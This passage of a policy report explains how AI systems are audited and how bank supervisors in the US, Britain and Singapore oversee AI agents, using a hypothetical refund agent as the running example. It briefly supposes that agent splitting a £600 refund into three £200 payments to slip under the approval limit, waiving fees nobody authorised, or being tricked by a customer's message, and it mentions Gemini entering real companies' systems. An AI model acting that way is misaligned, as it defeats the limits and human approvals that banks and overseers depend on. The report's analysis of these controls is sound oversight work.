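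An outside auditor might still not get involved. For credit scoring and most other listed high-risk uses, the provider checks its own compliance, and the Act requires no independent assessor. National authorities can inspect the system later. The EU has also postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

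The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to routine outside evaluation. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories with systemic-risk models agree to have qualified independent evaluators test the models as well as testing them themselves. They also agree to give some outside evaluators free access after release, including to versions with the fewest safeguards, and not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules.

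The code has two significant exceptions. A developer can skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also skip it if it searched early enough and found no qualified evaluator. The second exception is sensible while there are few evaluators, but it means a shortage can leave a new model without an outside test. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025.

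### The White House Accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes the companies' commitment to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor hired under it would therefore need a contract specifying its access. Without one, the company could decide what to show the auditor and whether to publish the findings.

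Embedded evaluators could see more, because they would work inside the company over a longer period. An evaluator who was present when a developer prepared a test could ask whether anyone had checked the network, instead of finding the answer in transcripts months later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to accepting embedded evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

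METR's investigations don't fulfil these promises. METR investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident in August, before the companies made the promises, and its agreement with Anthropic is separate from them. The promises also cover only the developers. An evaluator working in Anthropic's offices could study how the company trains and monitors Claude but would not see whether the bank's supplier had raised its refund limit.

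### Four levels of assurance

The word "audit" in laws and promises can refer to very different amounts of checking. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. AALs cover the whole audit, whereas Charnock and colleagues' access levels describe what an evaluator can see of a model.

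AAL-1 matches the best current practice. The auditor mostly examines a particular system and relies heavily on information from the company. Such an audit can show that a safeguard fails a test, but it can't rule out that the company left out something important. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier AI.

At AAL-2, the auditor gets more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the whole company. Depending on the audit's purpose, the evidence could include the model's internals, training processes, records of how the company uses its computing power, governance records and staff interviews. The paper recommends this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. An AAL-2 auditor could find problems that no test of a released model would reveal, such as managers routinely ignoring a safety team's objections.

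AAL-3 and AAL-4 require auditors to rely less and less on trust. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out materially significant deception by the company. Neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet, so the paper recommends research and early trials.

Anthropic's July review of its cyber tests, which overlooked the January incident, helps show how the levels differ. An AAL-1 auditor might have accepted Anthropic's selection of runs. An AAL-2 auditor would have had more reason to ask how Anthropic chose them, and might have found the missing transcripts. Anthropic apparently left them out by mistake, but only an AAL-4 auditor could have ruled out that it had hidden them deliberately.

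Brundage and colleagues also propose listing the conditions under which each finding holds and withdrawing the finding automatically when one of them changes. A finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes the model or the software around it. Automated monitoring would check for configuration changes, and auditors would return after a major release or incident. An annual report like the one in Illinois would miss many such changes. On Bedrock, for example, the rules on who could review Fable traffic changed twice within about six months.

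The proposal is less helpful on how to divide the work among developer, host and operator. It defines frontier AI auditing as verification of developers' claims, systems and practices. It also warns against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one component and draws a conclusion about the whole. That warning is a good argument for auditing an entire company, but it applies equally to the bank's agent, since even an excellent audit of Anthropic would cover only part of the product if AWS ran the filters and the supplier set the permissions.

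The paper's recommendation that governments require audits when they buy AI, especially for health and defence, could reach those companies indirectly. A large bank could similarly use its contracts to require its supplier to obtain audit reports from the host and developer. This depends on bargaining power, and a small supplier might have little with AWS.

### Objections to mandatory audits

The cost of an audit is hard to estimate. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news story republished by the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, reports that METR used about $400,000 in API credits to investigate OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. That is 0.08% of $500 million, the revenue above which a developer falls under the Illinois law. The figure excludes salaries, and a full audit would cover much more than one incident. Still, computing costs alone seem unlikely to be a great burden for a large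 developer, though they could be prohibitive for a small auditor.

Brundage and colleagues suggest limiting costs by matching the level of the audit to the stakes and automating procedures where possible. In Illinois, the penalty may be too low to make developers accept an expensive audit. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If an audit cost $2 million, a developer could save money by skipping its first audit and paying the fine, although the damage to its reputation might cost far more.

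Another objection is that auditors could leak trade secrets or details that would help attackers. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. They suggest letting only some members of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could summarize material too sensitive to share even on those terms. The auditor would then need a way to check the summary for accuracy, particularly if the developer supplied the AI system.

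Tight security can also weaken an audit. A registered auditor in California must keep for ten years the documents that support its results. That would be difficult if the developer allowed no copies or notes, so the parties would have to agree on who keeps the evidence and how the auditor can return to it.

Independence is harder to secure because the audited company usually chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois bans financial interests between the two and fees that depend on the audit's result, but an auditor who wants to be rehired the next year still has a reason to be lenient. An auditor may also depend on the company for its tools as well as its access. In METR's investigation, OpenAI provided the API credits for free, and METR used a model from the same family as those involved in the attack, though this doesn't show that METR's findings were biased.

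Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend disclosing financial relationships, standardising terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and setting waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors. They also want urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so some of their employers could benefit from more demand for audits. Their arguments don't depend on where they work, but governments should also hear from other people when they set the rules.

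There may also be too few qualified auditors. METR investigated both OpenAI and Anthropic within a few months, which would be less likely if many organisations could do the work. The paper suggests that auditors team up or subcontract when one organisation lacks the expertise and proposes an accreditation programme with different tiers and specialisms. It also recommends an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects and disciplines the firms that audit US public companies. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

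Under California's auditor registry, the state can investigate complaints and remove an auditor, but the law doesn't require routine inspections of auditors' work. Bank supervisors have more experience with continuous checking and already examine how banks validate and monitor their models.

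## How do bank supervisors check the AI models that banks use?

Bank supervisors usually check whether a bank has tested its own models properly, and seldom run tests themselves. They read the bank's test reports, question the staff who wrote them and look at what the bank did about the results. They can do this because the law gives them access to the bank's records, a right that outside auditors lack.

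### How an examination works

Three federal agencies examine banks in the United States. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) examines national banks. The Federal Reserve examines the companies that own banks and the state-chartered banks that have joined it, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) examines most other state-chartered banks. The bank with the refund agent does business in pounds, so British supervisors would examine it, but a US national bank could buy the same agent.

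Federal law requires a full on-site examination of each bank at least every 12 months, or every 18 months for well-run banks with less than $3 billion in assets. The largest banks have a dedicated team of examiners year-round. Examiners may look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. A bank can show them its lawyers' advice without losing the right to withhold it from everyone else.

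According to the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), a team of up to a dozen people may spend six to twelve weeks on one examination. They request information, discuss its meaning with the bank and document each conclusion. This makes it hard to cut corners, but the centre argues that it also impedes supervision when conditions change quickly. A supplier could rewrite the refund agent's instructions several times in twelve weeks.

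When examiners find a serious problem, they can issue a "matter requiring attention", a written notice that the bank has to correct the problem. They later check whether the correction worked. If the problem is worse, or the bank does nothing, the agency can issue a formal order or impose a fine.

The OCC and the FDIC have needed stronger grounds for these findings since 2 November 2026. *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) explains that examiners must now identify an actual violation of a banking-related law or an imprudent practice that meets the rule's criteria for material financial risk. The possibility of a future violation is not enough by itself. For example, examiners might find that employees approved every large refund without reading it, but that no customer was harmed and the bank lost little money. They could raise the problem with the bank, but they might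 not be able to issue a formal finding.

Bank supervisors may also have fewer people to find such problems. Mondaq's *2025 Wrap-Up Of Supervisory Changes At Federal Banking Agencies* reports that layoffs, retirements and voluntary departures have reduced the number of experienced examiners.

The OCC is more lenient with smaller banks. It no longer gives community banks (which it defines as those with less than $30 billion in assets) negative feedback solely for how often or how broadly they validate their models, according to ABA Banking Journal's *OCC to ease examination, licensing requirements for community banks* (2025).

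Examination reports are confidential, and a bank generally can't publish its own. If examiners found a fault in one bank's refund agent, they probably wouldn't tell another bank that was about to buy the same agent.

### The April 2026 guidance on models

For 15 years, US banks based their model risk management (how they list, test, approve and monitor models) on a Federal Reserve letter called SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

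The new guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method, system or approach that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. This includes a program that estimates a borrower's chance of default, but not a spreadsheet that adds up loan payments. It also excludes software that blocks every card payment above $5,000, because that software follows a fixed rule and applies no such theory.

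How much checking a model needs depends largely on its materiality, which combines its exposure (how much the bank's decisions depend on its output) and its purpose (what the bank uses it for). A model that predicts defaults on $20 billion of mortgages is clearly material. A model that predicts how many customers will visit a branch each day probably isn't, so the bank may only need to know that it exists, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it matter more.

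Materiality is separate from a model's inherent risk, which comes from its complexity, assumptions and data. Even an accurate model can be risky if a bank uses it for the wrong purpose, such as applying the mortgage model to small businesses.

Banks commonly keep an inventory of the models they are using or developing. It should contain enough information to understand the risk of each model and of all of them together. For example, ten models might each pass their own tests but all assume that house prices won't fall, so a fall in prices could make all ten wrong at once.

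The agencies also want each model to face "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who have relevant knowledge, enough independence to stay objective, and enough influence in the bank to get the model changed, for example by delaying its launch when they find a flaw. A manager whose bonus depends on the launch isn't independent enough. The experts can be the bank's own employees, because the agencies consider the rigour of the review more important than the reviewers' place in the organisation.

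Much of this challenge happens during validation, which assesses whether a model performs as expected and what its limits are. Banks normally validate a model before they first use it. If a bank urgently needs the model sooner, it should tell users about the limitations and consider controls such as closer monitoring or limits on use.

Validation has three parts:

- **Conceptual soundness.** Reviewers examine the model's design, assumptions and data, and the tests its developers ran. For the mortgage model, they might ask why the data left out the last recession. If a model's theory is hard to inspect, they can compare its results with another model's.
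- **Outcomes analysis.** Reviewers compare the model's output with what happened. If the model predicted that 2% of borrowers would default and 5% did, the bank may need to adjust or rebuild it.
- **Ongoing monitoring.** The bank checks whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change. A model built on salaried borrowers may do badly once the bank starts lending to the self-employed.

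SR 11-7 told banks to review every model at least once a year. SR 26-2 sets no such interval and lets the timing depend on factors such as the model's purpose and how often it changes. Banks therefore have less reason to retest a model that hasn't changed, but examiners have no fixed date after which a review is late.

### Comparing forecasts with losses

A clear example of outcomes analysis is a test of value-at-risk models, which estimate how much a bank could lose on its trading in a day. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, introduced the test in 1996. A 99% value-at-risk of $10 million means that, by the model's estimate, the bank will lose more than $10 million on only one day in 100.

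Every day on which the loss exceeds the estimate is an "exception". Over 250 trading days, about a year, a correct model should produce

250 × 0.01 = 2.5 exceptions

on average. The actual number varies by chance. If the days are independent, the probability of exactly k exceptions is

P(k) = C(250, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. The committee used probabilities like these to divide the results into three zones. The last column of the table applies the same formula to a model that is wrong twice as often as it should be, with exceptions on 2% of days.

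| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Chance if the model is correct | Chance if the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 89.2% | 43.9% |
| 5–9 | Yellow | 10.8% | 53.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | 0.03% | 3.0% |

In the green zone, the supervisor normally takes no action. In the yellow zone, the bank generally has to hold more capital as the number of exceptions rises. In the red zone, the supervisor presumes the model is faulty.

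A red result is strong evidence of a bad model, since a correct model would produce one about once in 4,000 years. A green result is much weaker evidence of a good one. A model with twice the proper rate of exceptions would land in the green zone 44% of the time, because 250 days is a small sample for an event that should be rare. Real exceptions also tend to cluster during market crises, so the days aren't fully independent and the true error rates are probably higher.

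The test is still unusually good by the standards of model validation. Each day provides a forecast and an actual loss to compare, and the bank can't choose easier days.

### Questions about AI before November

SR 26-2 does not apply directly to the refund agent. In a footnote, the agencies excluded generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which can take actions, and called both "novel and rapidly evolving". The agent would have fit the guidance poorly anyway, because it mostly produces sentences and requests to use tools rather than quantitative estimates. The agencies said only that a bank's existing risk management should guide its controls for anything the guidance leaves out.

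The guidance is not enforceable, even for the models it covers. The agencies will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it, but they can still act if poor model risk management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

In the OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), which accompanied the guidance, the agencies promised a request for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. An opinion piece in the trade publication American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, complained that bankers had to work out many questions about agentic AI by themselves.

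Examiners were looking at AI in the meantime. In May, the OCC warned that AI was making cyberattacks on banks faster, larger and more sophisticated, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). New York's Department of Financial Services said in an advisory the same month that banks might need extra testing and human review of AI-written code before using it. By October, all three federal agencies were asking banks about their AI controls, as Crowell & Moring note, citing Reuters. Examiners' requests to individual banks are confidential, so less is publicly known about exactly what they asked.

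### The OCC's framework for AI agents

On 4 November 2026, the OCC announced a framework for its examiners to use on these questions in Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for what federal law had called artificial intelligence, so it covers ordinary chatbots too. In a footnote to the framework, the OCC (2026) discloses that it prepared the document with the help of AI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

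The framework is for examiners, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. It creates no new requirements, and examiners are not supposed to treat AI as a separate category of risk. If the refund agent pays the wrong customer, that is an operational risk like any other payment error.

The main principle is that controls should become stricter as the possible consequences of failure grow. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps employees write drafts. SR 26-2 would not have counted the simple agent as a model.

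The OCC groups 16 components into six pillars. Two components, human oversight and cybersecurity, appear under more than one pillar. The last column gives example questions an examiner could ask about the refund agent.

| Pillar | Components | Possible question about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | Which refunds may it pay by itself? |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality | What would a week of wrong refunds cost? |
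| Control | Human oversight; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity | Could a customer's message trick it into paying? |
| Oversight | Governance and accountability; human oversight; performance monitoring; reporting | Which executive is responsible for it? |
| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | Who can switch it off, and what happens to waiting customers? |
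| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; supplier risk; internal audit and independent challenge | What shows that the refund limit worked last month? |

### Which tier the refund agent belongs in

The OCC's framework includes four illustrative tiers of risk. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors behind them: the consequences of a decision, whether someone can reverse it, the effect on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, explainability, and where the system comes from. The OCC doesn't combine these into a score or attach fixed controls to each tier.

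| Tier | Typical features | The OCC's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Critical | Acts directly, with high impact and little chance of reversal; at least partly autonomous | Autonomous payment agent; real-time credit decisions; releasing fraud holds |
| 2: High | Acts directly or strongly influences decisions; a person monitors it | AI-assisted underwriting; messages to customers that an agent initiates; handling money-laundering alerts |
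| 3: Moderate | Supports decisions that a person must approve; reversible; limited sensitive data | Summarising documents for credit memos; research |
| 4: Low | No customer or financial data; takes no direct action | Internal productivity tools; general questions from employees |

The refund agent writes to customers, which places it roughly in Tier 2. But it also pays refunds of up to £250 without human approval, so for those payments it resembles the autonomous payment agent in Tier 1. A single £250 mistake has little impact, and the bank could probably reverse it if the customer still had the money, but 4,000 such mistakes would cost £1 million.

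The agent could also get around the limit by giving the customer who wants £600 back three refunds of £200, none of which needs approval. It might do this without malice, just because small refunds go through and a large one has to wait. The bank could prevent this with a limit on total refunds per customer, and reduce the damage from a wider failure with a limit on total refunds per hour.

Tier 2 seems reasonable if both limits are in place and someone is watching the agent. Without these safeguards, an examiner would have a good case for Tier 1. Stopping the agent from paying small refunds on its own would make the payments less risky, but the agent would not move to Tier 3 because it would still talk to customers and read their transactions.

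If the bank raised the limit from £250 to £5,000, the agent's tier could change even though the model's weights would not, so the bank would have to classify the agent again. The inventory would therefore need to record the agent's permissions as well as its model.

### Boundaries that someone can test

A bank may write down an agent's purpose before deploying it and again after any material change. In passages quoted in Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the OCC suggests stating the agent's boundaries in testable terms. The bank can also specify which actions the agent may take alone, which require approval, and when it must abstain or refer the matter to a person.

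"Never pays a customer more than £250 in 24 hours without a recorded approval" would qualify, while "handles refund requests responsibly" would not.

The OCC adds that examiners may treat activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable. For example, an AI agent might waive an overdraft fee for a customer who deserved it, although nobody had authorised the agent to waive fees. The bank might have made the same decision, but the controls on the agent's permissions would still have failed, and the same gap might let it waive a fee it shouldn't.

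This rule is much better than judging agents only by their results. Gemini's entry into three real companies' systems would have counted as a failure under it, even though the model then stopped.

### Repeating the validation

A value-at-risk model always gives the same estimate from the same data, but the refund agent's answers vary and can change after any update to the model or its instructions. According to Steptoe, the OCC recognises that validating such systems once may not be enough.

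The OCC draws on model risk management but doesn't apply it unchanged. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the scope, frequency and independence of the checks depend on the possible consequences, how fast the system changes, how variable its answers are, and how much it relies on outside models that others keep updating. All four factors call for demanding checks on the refund agent.

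The suggested tests include deliberate attacks by human testers and using one language model to grade another's answers. Grading by a model is much cheaper, so a bank could do it after every change, but it may miss some failures. Reviewers would need to check a sample of the grades by hand.

The bank could test the agent on a fixed set of requests each night, and run a full validation whenever the supplier announced a change or the nightly results shifted. This would catch many changes that an annual validation would miss, but the bank would still need the supplier to report changes too small or too rare for the nightly test to detect. The OCC does not prescribe such a schedule.

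Averages can also hide the failures that matter most, because they count a payment to a thief the same as a spelling mistake. The OCC therefore suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm.

### Human approval that does something

The OCC distinguishes two kinds of human oversight. A "human in the loop" reviews and approves an action before it happens, as the bank's employee does for refunds above £250. A "human on the loop" watches the system and can intervene in practice. The bank would need this second kind for smaller refunds.

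National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* explains that a reviewer may need the expertise, information, time and authority to reject or stop an action. The OCC warns against reducing the human role to "a nominal click". Too many approvals can make oversight useless. For example, an employee who approves 400 refunds in an eight-hour shift without breaks has 72 seconds per refund to read the conversation, check the transactions and decide.

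Approval records alone may not show whether employees read the refund requests they approve. If they approve 99.8% of requests, the agent might be very accurate or the employees might not be reading. The bank could find out by adding requests with known errors to the queue, in a way that prevents any actual payment. If the reviewers caught all 60 of them, the bank could be 95% confident that they miss no more than about 5% of similar errors. An examiner would learn much more from that result than from a policy stating that a person reviews each refund.

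### Evidence that the controls worked

The assurance pillar covers evidence that controls keep working. An outside auditor has to establish something close to this, using similar records. The National Law Review article advises banks to keep enough evidence to reconstruct important outputs and actions, including the inputs, sources, tool requests, approvals, overrides and changes to the system.

To reconstruct the £600 refund, an examiner would need the customer's message, the transactions shown to the agent, the agent's request to the refund tool, the name of the approver and the time of approval. The examiner would also need the version of the instructions in force that day.

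Ordinary computer monitoring may miss an agent's misbehavior, since the servers may be running and replies arriving on time while the agent pays refunds to the wrong people. The OCC points to controls such as circuit breakers, which stop a system automatically when it crosses a limit, and kill switches, which let a person stop it. A bank could set a circuit breaker to halt refunds once they passed £10,000 in an hour, then trigger it each month in a test copy of the system and keep the results.

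It is less clear how much pressure examiners can apply. Mayer Brown describes the framework's language as largely permissive, often saying what a bank "may" or "could" do. Examiners can't issue a matter requiring attention just because a bank fails to follow the framework, and a stricter standard for issuing those findings took effect only two days before the OCC released it. Examiners therefore received more detailed questions about AI just as it became harder to compel a bank to act on the answers.

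Supervisors have more leverage where existing law already applies. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* highlights false statements about fees, interest rates, account status and bank policies, which may break consumer protection law whether an employee or an AI agent makes them. If the refund agent told customers that a £30 fee did not exist and the bank then charged it, examiners might have a violation to cite. Their case would be weaker if they found only the poor testing, before any customer had received a false answer.

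### Britain and Singapore

The British rules fit the refund agent better than SR 26-2 does. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' financial soundness, has applied its supervisory statement SS1/23 since May 2024. The statement's definition of a model includes qualitative outputs as well as numbers and doesn't exclude generative AI, so the agent would probably count as a model. Banks are also supposed to consider similar controls for rule-based systems that have a material effect on their decisions, even when they are not models.

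The five principles in SS1/23 cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce the remaining risk. A bank must make a named senior manager responsible for the whole system. The PRA expects banks to follow the statement, whereas the US agencies say they will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring theirs.

SS1/23 applies only to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. These are mostly larger banks. If the bank with the refund agent lacked that permission, its supervisors would have to rely on more general rules about governance and operational risk.

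British regulators can also order a bank to pay for a report by a "skilled person", an outside expert whom the regulator approves or appoints. This is closer to an outside audit than anything in the OCC's framework. A skilled person could test the refund limit in detail, so the regulator would not need its own AI specialists.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines specifically for AI in November 2025. They cover generative AI and AI agents and apply to all financial institutions, including insurers and small banks. Under the proposal, an institution would keep an inventory of its AI uses and rate each one by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the institution relies on it. The institution would also apply controls throughout each system's life, from data and testing to human oversight, monitoring and changes.

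Singapore's proposal gives more weight to complexity than the OCC's framework, which is based mainly on consequences. Under Singapore's proposal, the simple agent that can make payments would rate high on impact and low on complexity, while the drafting assistant would be the reverse. The refund agent would rate fairly high on both, and its rating for reliance would depend on how many employees the bank kept to handle refunds without it.

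Singapore's supervisory guidelines are not legally binding, but the authority can consider a firm's compliance when it assesses how risky the firm is. A bank that ignored them could therefore face closer supervision without having broken a law, so the authority can respond to weak testing before a customer is harmed.

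## How do bank supervisors reach a bank's suppliers?

Examiners can question the bank about its refund agent, but the supplier, the host and the developer hold much of the evidence. Supervisors can reach those companies indirectly, by making the bank answer for its supplier, or directly, by examining the supplier themselves. The indirect route covers every supplier, but it depends on what the bank can demand under its contract. Supervisors examine far fewer companies directly. The EU's first list of companies it oversees directly, published in November 2025, includes the largest cloud hosts but no company that mainly develops AI models.

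### Making the bank answer for its supplier

In the United States, the indirect route is based on the *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (Federal Register, 2023), issued jointly by the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC. A bank that uses a supplier is as responsible for keeping the work safe and legal as if it did the work itself. If the refund agent misstates a fee, the bank is still responsible, even though the supplier wrote the agent's instructions.

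The guidance does not have the force of law. But examiners review how a bank manages its suppliers as part of ordinary supervision, and the agencies can act against violations of law or unsafe practices by the bank or its supplier, according to Winston & Strawn's *US Federal Banking Regulators Release Final Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Risk Management*.

The federal banking agencies' guidance on third-party risk management divides a bank's relationship with a supplier into five stages: planning, due diligence, contract negotiation, ongoing monitoring and termination (Mondaq, *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updates To Interagency Third-Party Risk Management Guidance*, 2026).

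Due diligence is the bank's investigation of a supplier before they sign a contract. For the refund agent, the bank could ask for tests of the £250 limit, the names of the host and the model, and a list of people who can change the instructions. This is a good time to ask, because the supplier still wants the sale.

The guidance then lists 17 matters to consider in the contract, including a right to audit, continuity of service and the use of subcontractors. KPMG's *Third Party Risk Management* (2023) also mentions performance measures and duties to keep data and give access to it. These are suggestions for the bank's negotiators, so the bank has a right to audit only if the supplier agrees to one. For the refund agent, a useful audit right would cover old versions of the instructions, the history of permissions and tests in a copy of the product. A right to visit the supplier's offices once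 a year would be much less useful.

The bank would also want notice of changes. Contracts commonly require a supplier to report a merger or a new subcontractor, but editing one sentence of the refund agent's instructions could change how it behaves. The contract would also have to require the supplier to report changes such as a new model version, new instructions, a new tool or a move to another host.

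Banks must by law tell regulators about a serious breach within 36 hours, as Pape (2026) explains in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*. Under the same rule, a company that provides certain services to a bank must tell the bank as soon as possible about a computer-security incident that is likely to disrupt those services for four hours or more. If a faulty update removed the refund limit for a week but the agent kept answering promptly, the supplier might have no duty to report it, because nothing would have interrupted the service. The contract could fill this gap by requiring the supplier to report any refund above £250 that lacks a recorded approval.

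Suppliers have reason to be careful about what they hand over, because examiners' files may contain a supplier's instructions and security tests, and regulators can suffer breaches. According to Pape, regulators have promised in a memo to tell banks about such breaches within 72 hours, but nobody can enforce the memo.

The bank also needs an exit plan in case the supplier fails or the relationship ends. The bank could switch suppliers, build its own agent or return the work to employees. Switching wouldn't help if the fault lay in the model and the new supplier used the same one. The plan should specify who keeps the logs, since an auditor may need them after the contract ends.

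The guidance is weaker on the host, AWS, and the developer, Anthropic, with which the bank may have no contract. If a subcontractor adds risk, the bank is responsible for understanding how its supplier oversees that subcontractor, according to the accounting firm Wolf & Company. The bank would therefore ask its supplier how it oversees both companies. A small supplier may do little more than read their published terms, and the bank would then have to decide whether that was enough.

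Examiners may also visit less often. In September 2026, the agencies doubled the asset limit for well-run banks that can go 18 months between full examinations, from $3 billion to $6 billion, according to Mondaq's *Agencies Propose Revisions To Third-Party Risk Management Guidance*.

### What the 2026 proposal would change

On 11 September 2026, the three agencies and the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), which supervises credit unions, proposed to replace the 2023 guidance. They have since extended the comment deadline from 16 November to 16 December 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The 2023 guidance remains in effect until they adopt a final replacement.

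The agencies believe that many banks and examiners treated the 2023 guidance as a checklist. National Law Review's *New Proposed Risk Management Guidance* describes banks that struggled to tell which items mattered for a company that runs their accounts and which mattered for one that maintains their buildings. The proposal would replace the guidance's five stages with four components: assessing risks, overseeing them in proportion to their significance, deciding which remaining risks to accept, and governance.

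The risk assessment would determine how much checking follows. The 2023 guidance calls for closer oversight of suppliers that support "critical activities". The proposal would replace that category with a test based on the size and likelihood of the harm (Morrison Foerster, *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance*, 2026). A relationship would be higher-risk if a disruption, attack or similar event could cause a non-trivial violation of law, material financial harm, or significant disruption to operations or customers. There must also be a material likelihood of that outcome (National Law Review, 2026).

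The refund agent could fall on either side of this test. If a circuit breaker halts refunds at £10,000 an hour, a faulty agent staying just below that limit could lose almost £240,000 in a day, which a large bank could easily absorb. The bank might reasonably call the relationship lower-risk on financial grounds and ask the supplier for less evidence. But if the agent handled most customer contact, an outage could disrupt many customers, and the bank would have to estimate how likely that was.

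After its checks, the bank could accept the remaining risk. The agencies would not expect it to eliminate all risk from suppliers, as long as the rest is within the limits the bank has set for itself, according to National Law Review's *Federal Banking Agencies Propose Overhaul of Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). For example, the bank might be unable to verify the host's filters and decide to use the agent anyway, which is sensible if the refund limit works without those filters. An outside auditor should ask for the record of that decision, because it identifies a control that nobody has checked.

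The change for subcontractors matters most here. A supplier's use of a subcontractor would not by itself create a relationship between the bank and the subcontractor, or a presumption that the bank should oversee the subcontractor directly. The bank could rely on its contract with the supplier and check how the supplier manages its subcontractors. This would save banks a lot of paperwork that probably achieves little, since few banks can make AWS answer a questionnaire. But it would also leave a small software company, which has even less bargaining power than the bank, to oversee AWS and Anthropic.

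The proposal also contains no list of expected contract terms, and an examiner could not criticize a bank solely because its contract lacked a right to audit. But if a supplier won't provide information that the bank reasonably needs, the bank may find that public sources are inadequate substitutes and that the relationship is too risky. A bank could raise this in negotiations with a supplier that refuses to show its instructions.

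The guidance would also not be enforceable. The agencies could not take supervisory action against a bank solely for departing from it, but they could still act on violations of law, unsafe practices or material risks from poor management of suppliers. Mondaq's *Federal Financial Agencies Shift Third Party Risk Management* (2026) notes repeated promises that examiners will give "due consideration" to a bank's reasonable decisions.

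The proposal will probably lead to a lighter regime, because it explicitly limits examiners. National Law Review's *Banking Agencies Propose More Prescriptive Third-Party Risk Management Framework*, however, argues that the proposal is more demanding than it sounds, because it describes a board-approved policy and detailed practices for contracts, monitoring and termination. Banks may well follow these details to be safe, as they did in 2023.

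The same article discusses the FDIC's idea of an industry body that would write standards and certify suppliers against them. If 50 banks used the refund agent, one certification could replace much of the work in 50 separate investigations. Each bank would still have to check its own permissions and settings, which a shared certificate would not cover.

### Examining the supplier under US law

The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets a bank's federal supervisor regulate and examine certain services that another company performs for the bank, as if the bank were doing the work on its own premises. Hudson Cook's *OCC Requests Feedback on Community Banks' Engagement* describes a recent OCC reminder of this power. The bank must notify its supervisor of the relationship within 30 days of signing the contract or of the work starting, whichever comes first.

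The services covered by the Act include sorting checks, calculating interest, sending statements, and other "clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical, or similar functions". Although this list is dated, the agencies have long applied the Act to computer services that do this kind of work. The refund agent answers letters and starts payments, which are clerical tasks, so the Act probably covers its supplier.

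The Act applies less clearly to the host, AWS. It covers work that a bank "causes to be performed for itself, by contract or otherwise", so it may not matter that the bank has no contract with AWS. The OCC's November 2025 request for information also lists cloud processing, cloud storage and artificial intelligence among the essential functions that suppliers provide to community banks. But AWS could argue that it provides general computing to the supplier and performs no banking service for anyone, and the OCC's request does not settle that legal question.

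The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that Federal Reserve examiners had visited an Amazon facility in Virginia that April. An Amazon employee reportedly accompanied them, and they could read documents on Amazon's laptops but not take any away. Banks were using Amazon's cloud directly by then, so the visit is only weak evidence that examiners would visit the company that hosts a small supplier's refund agent.

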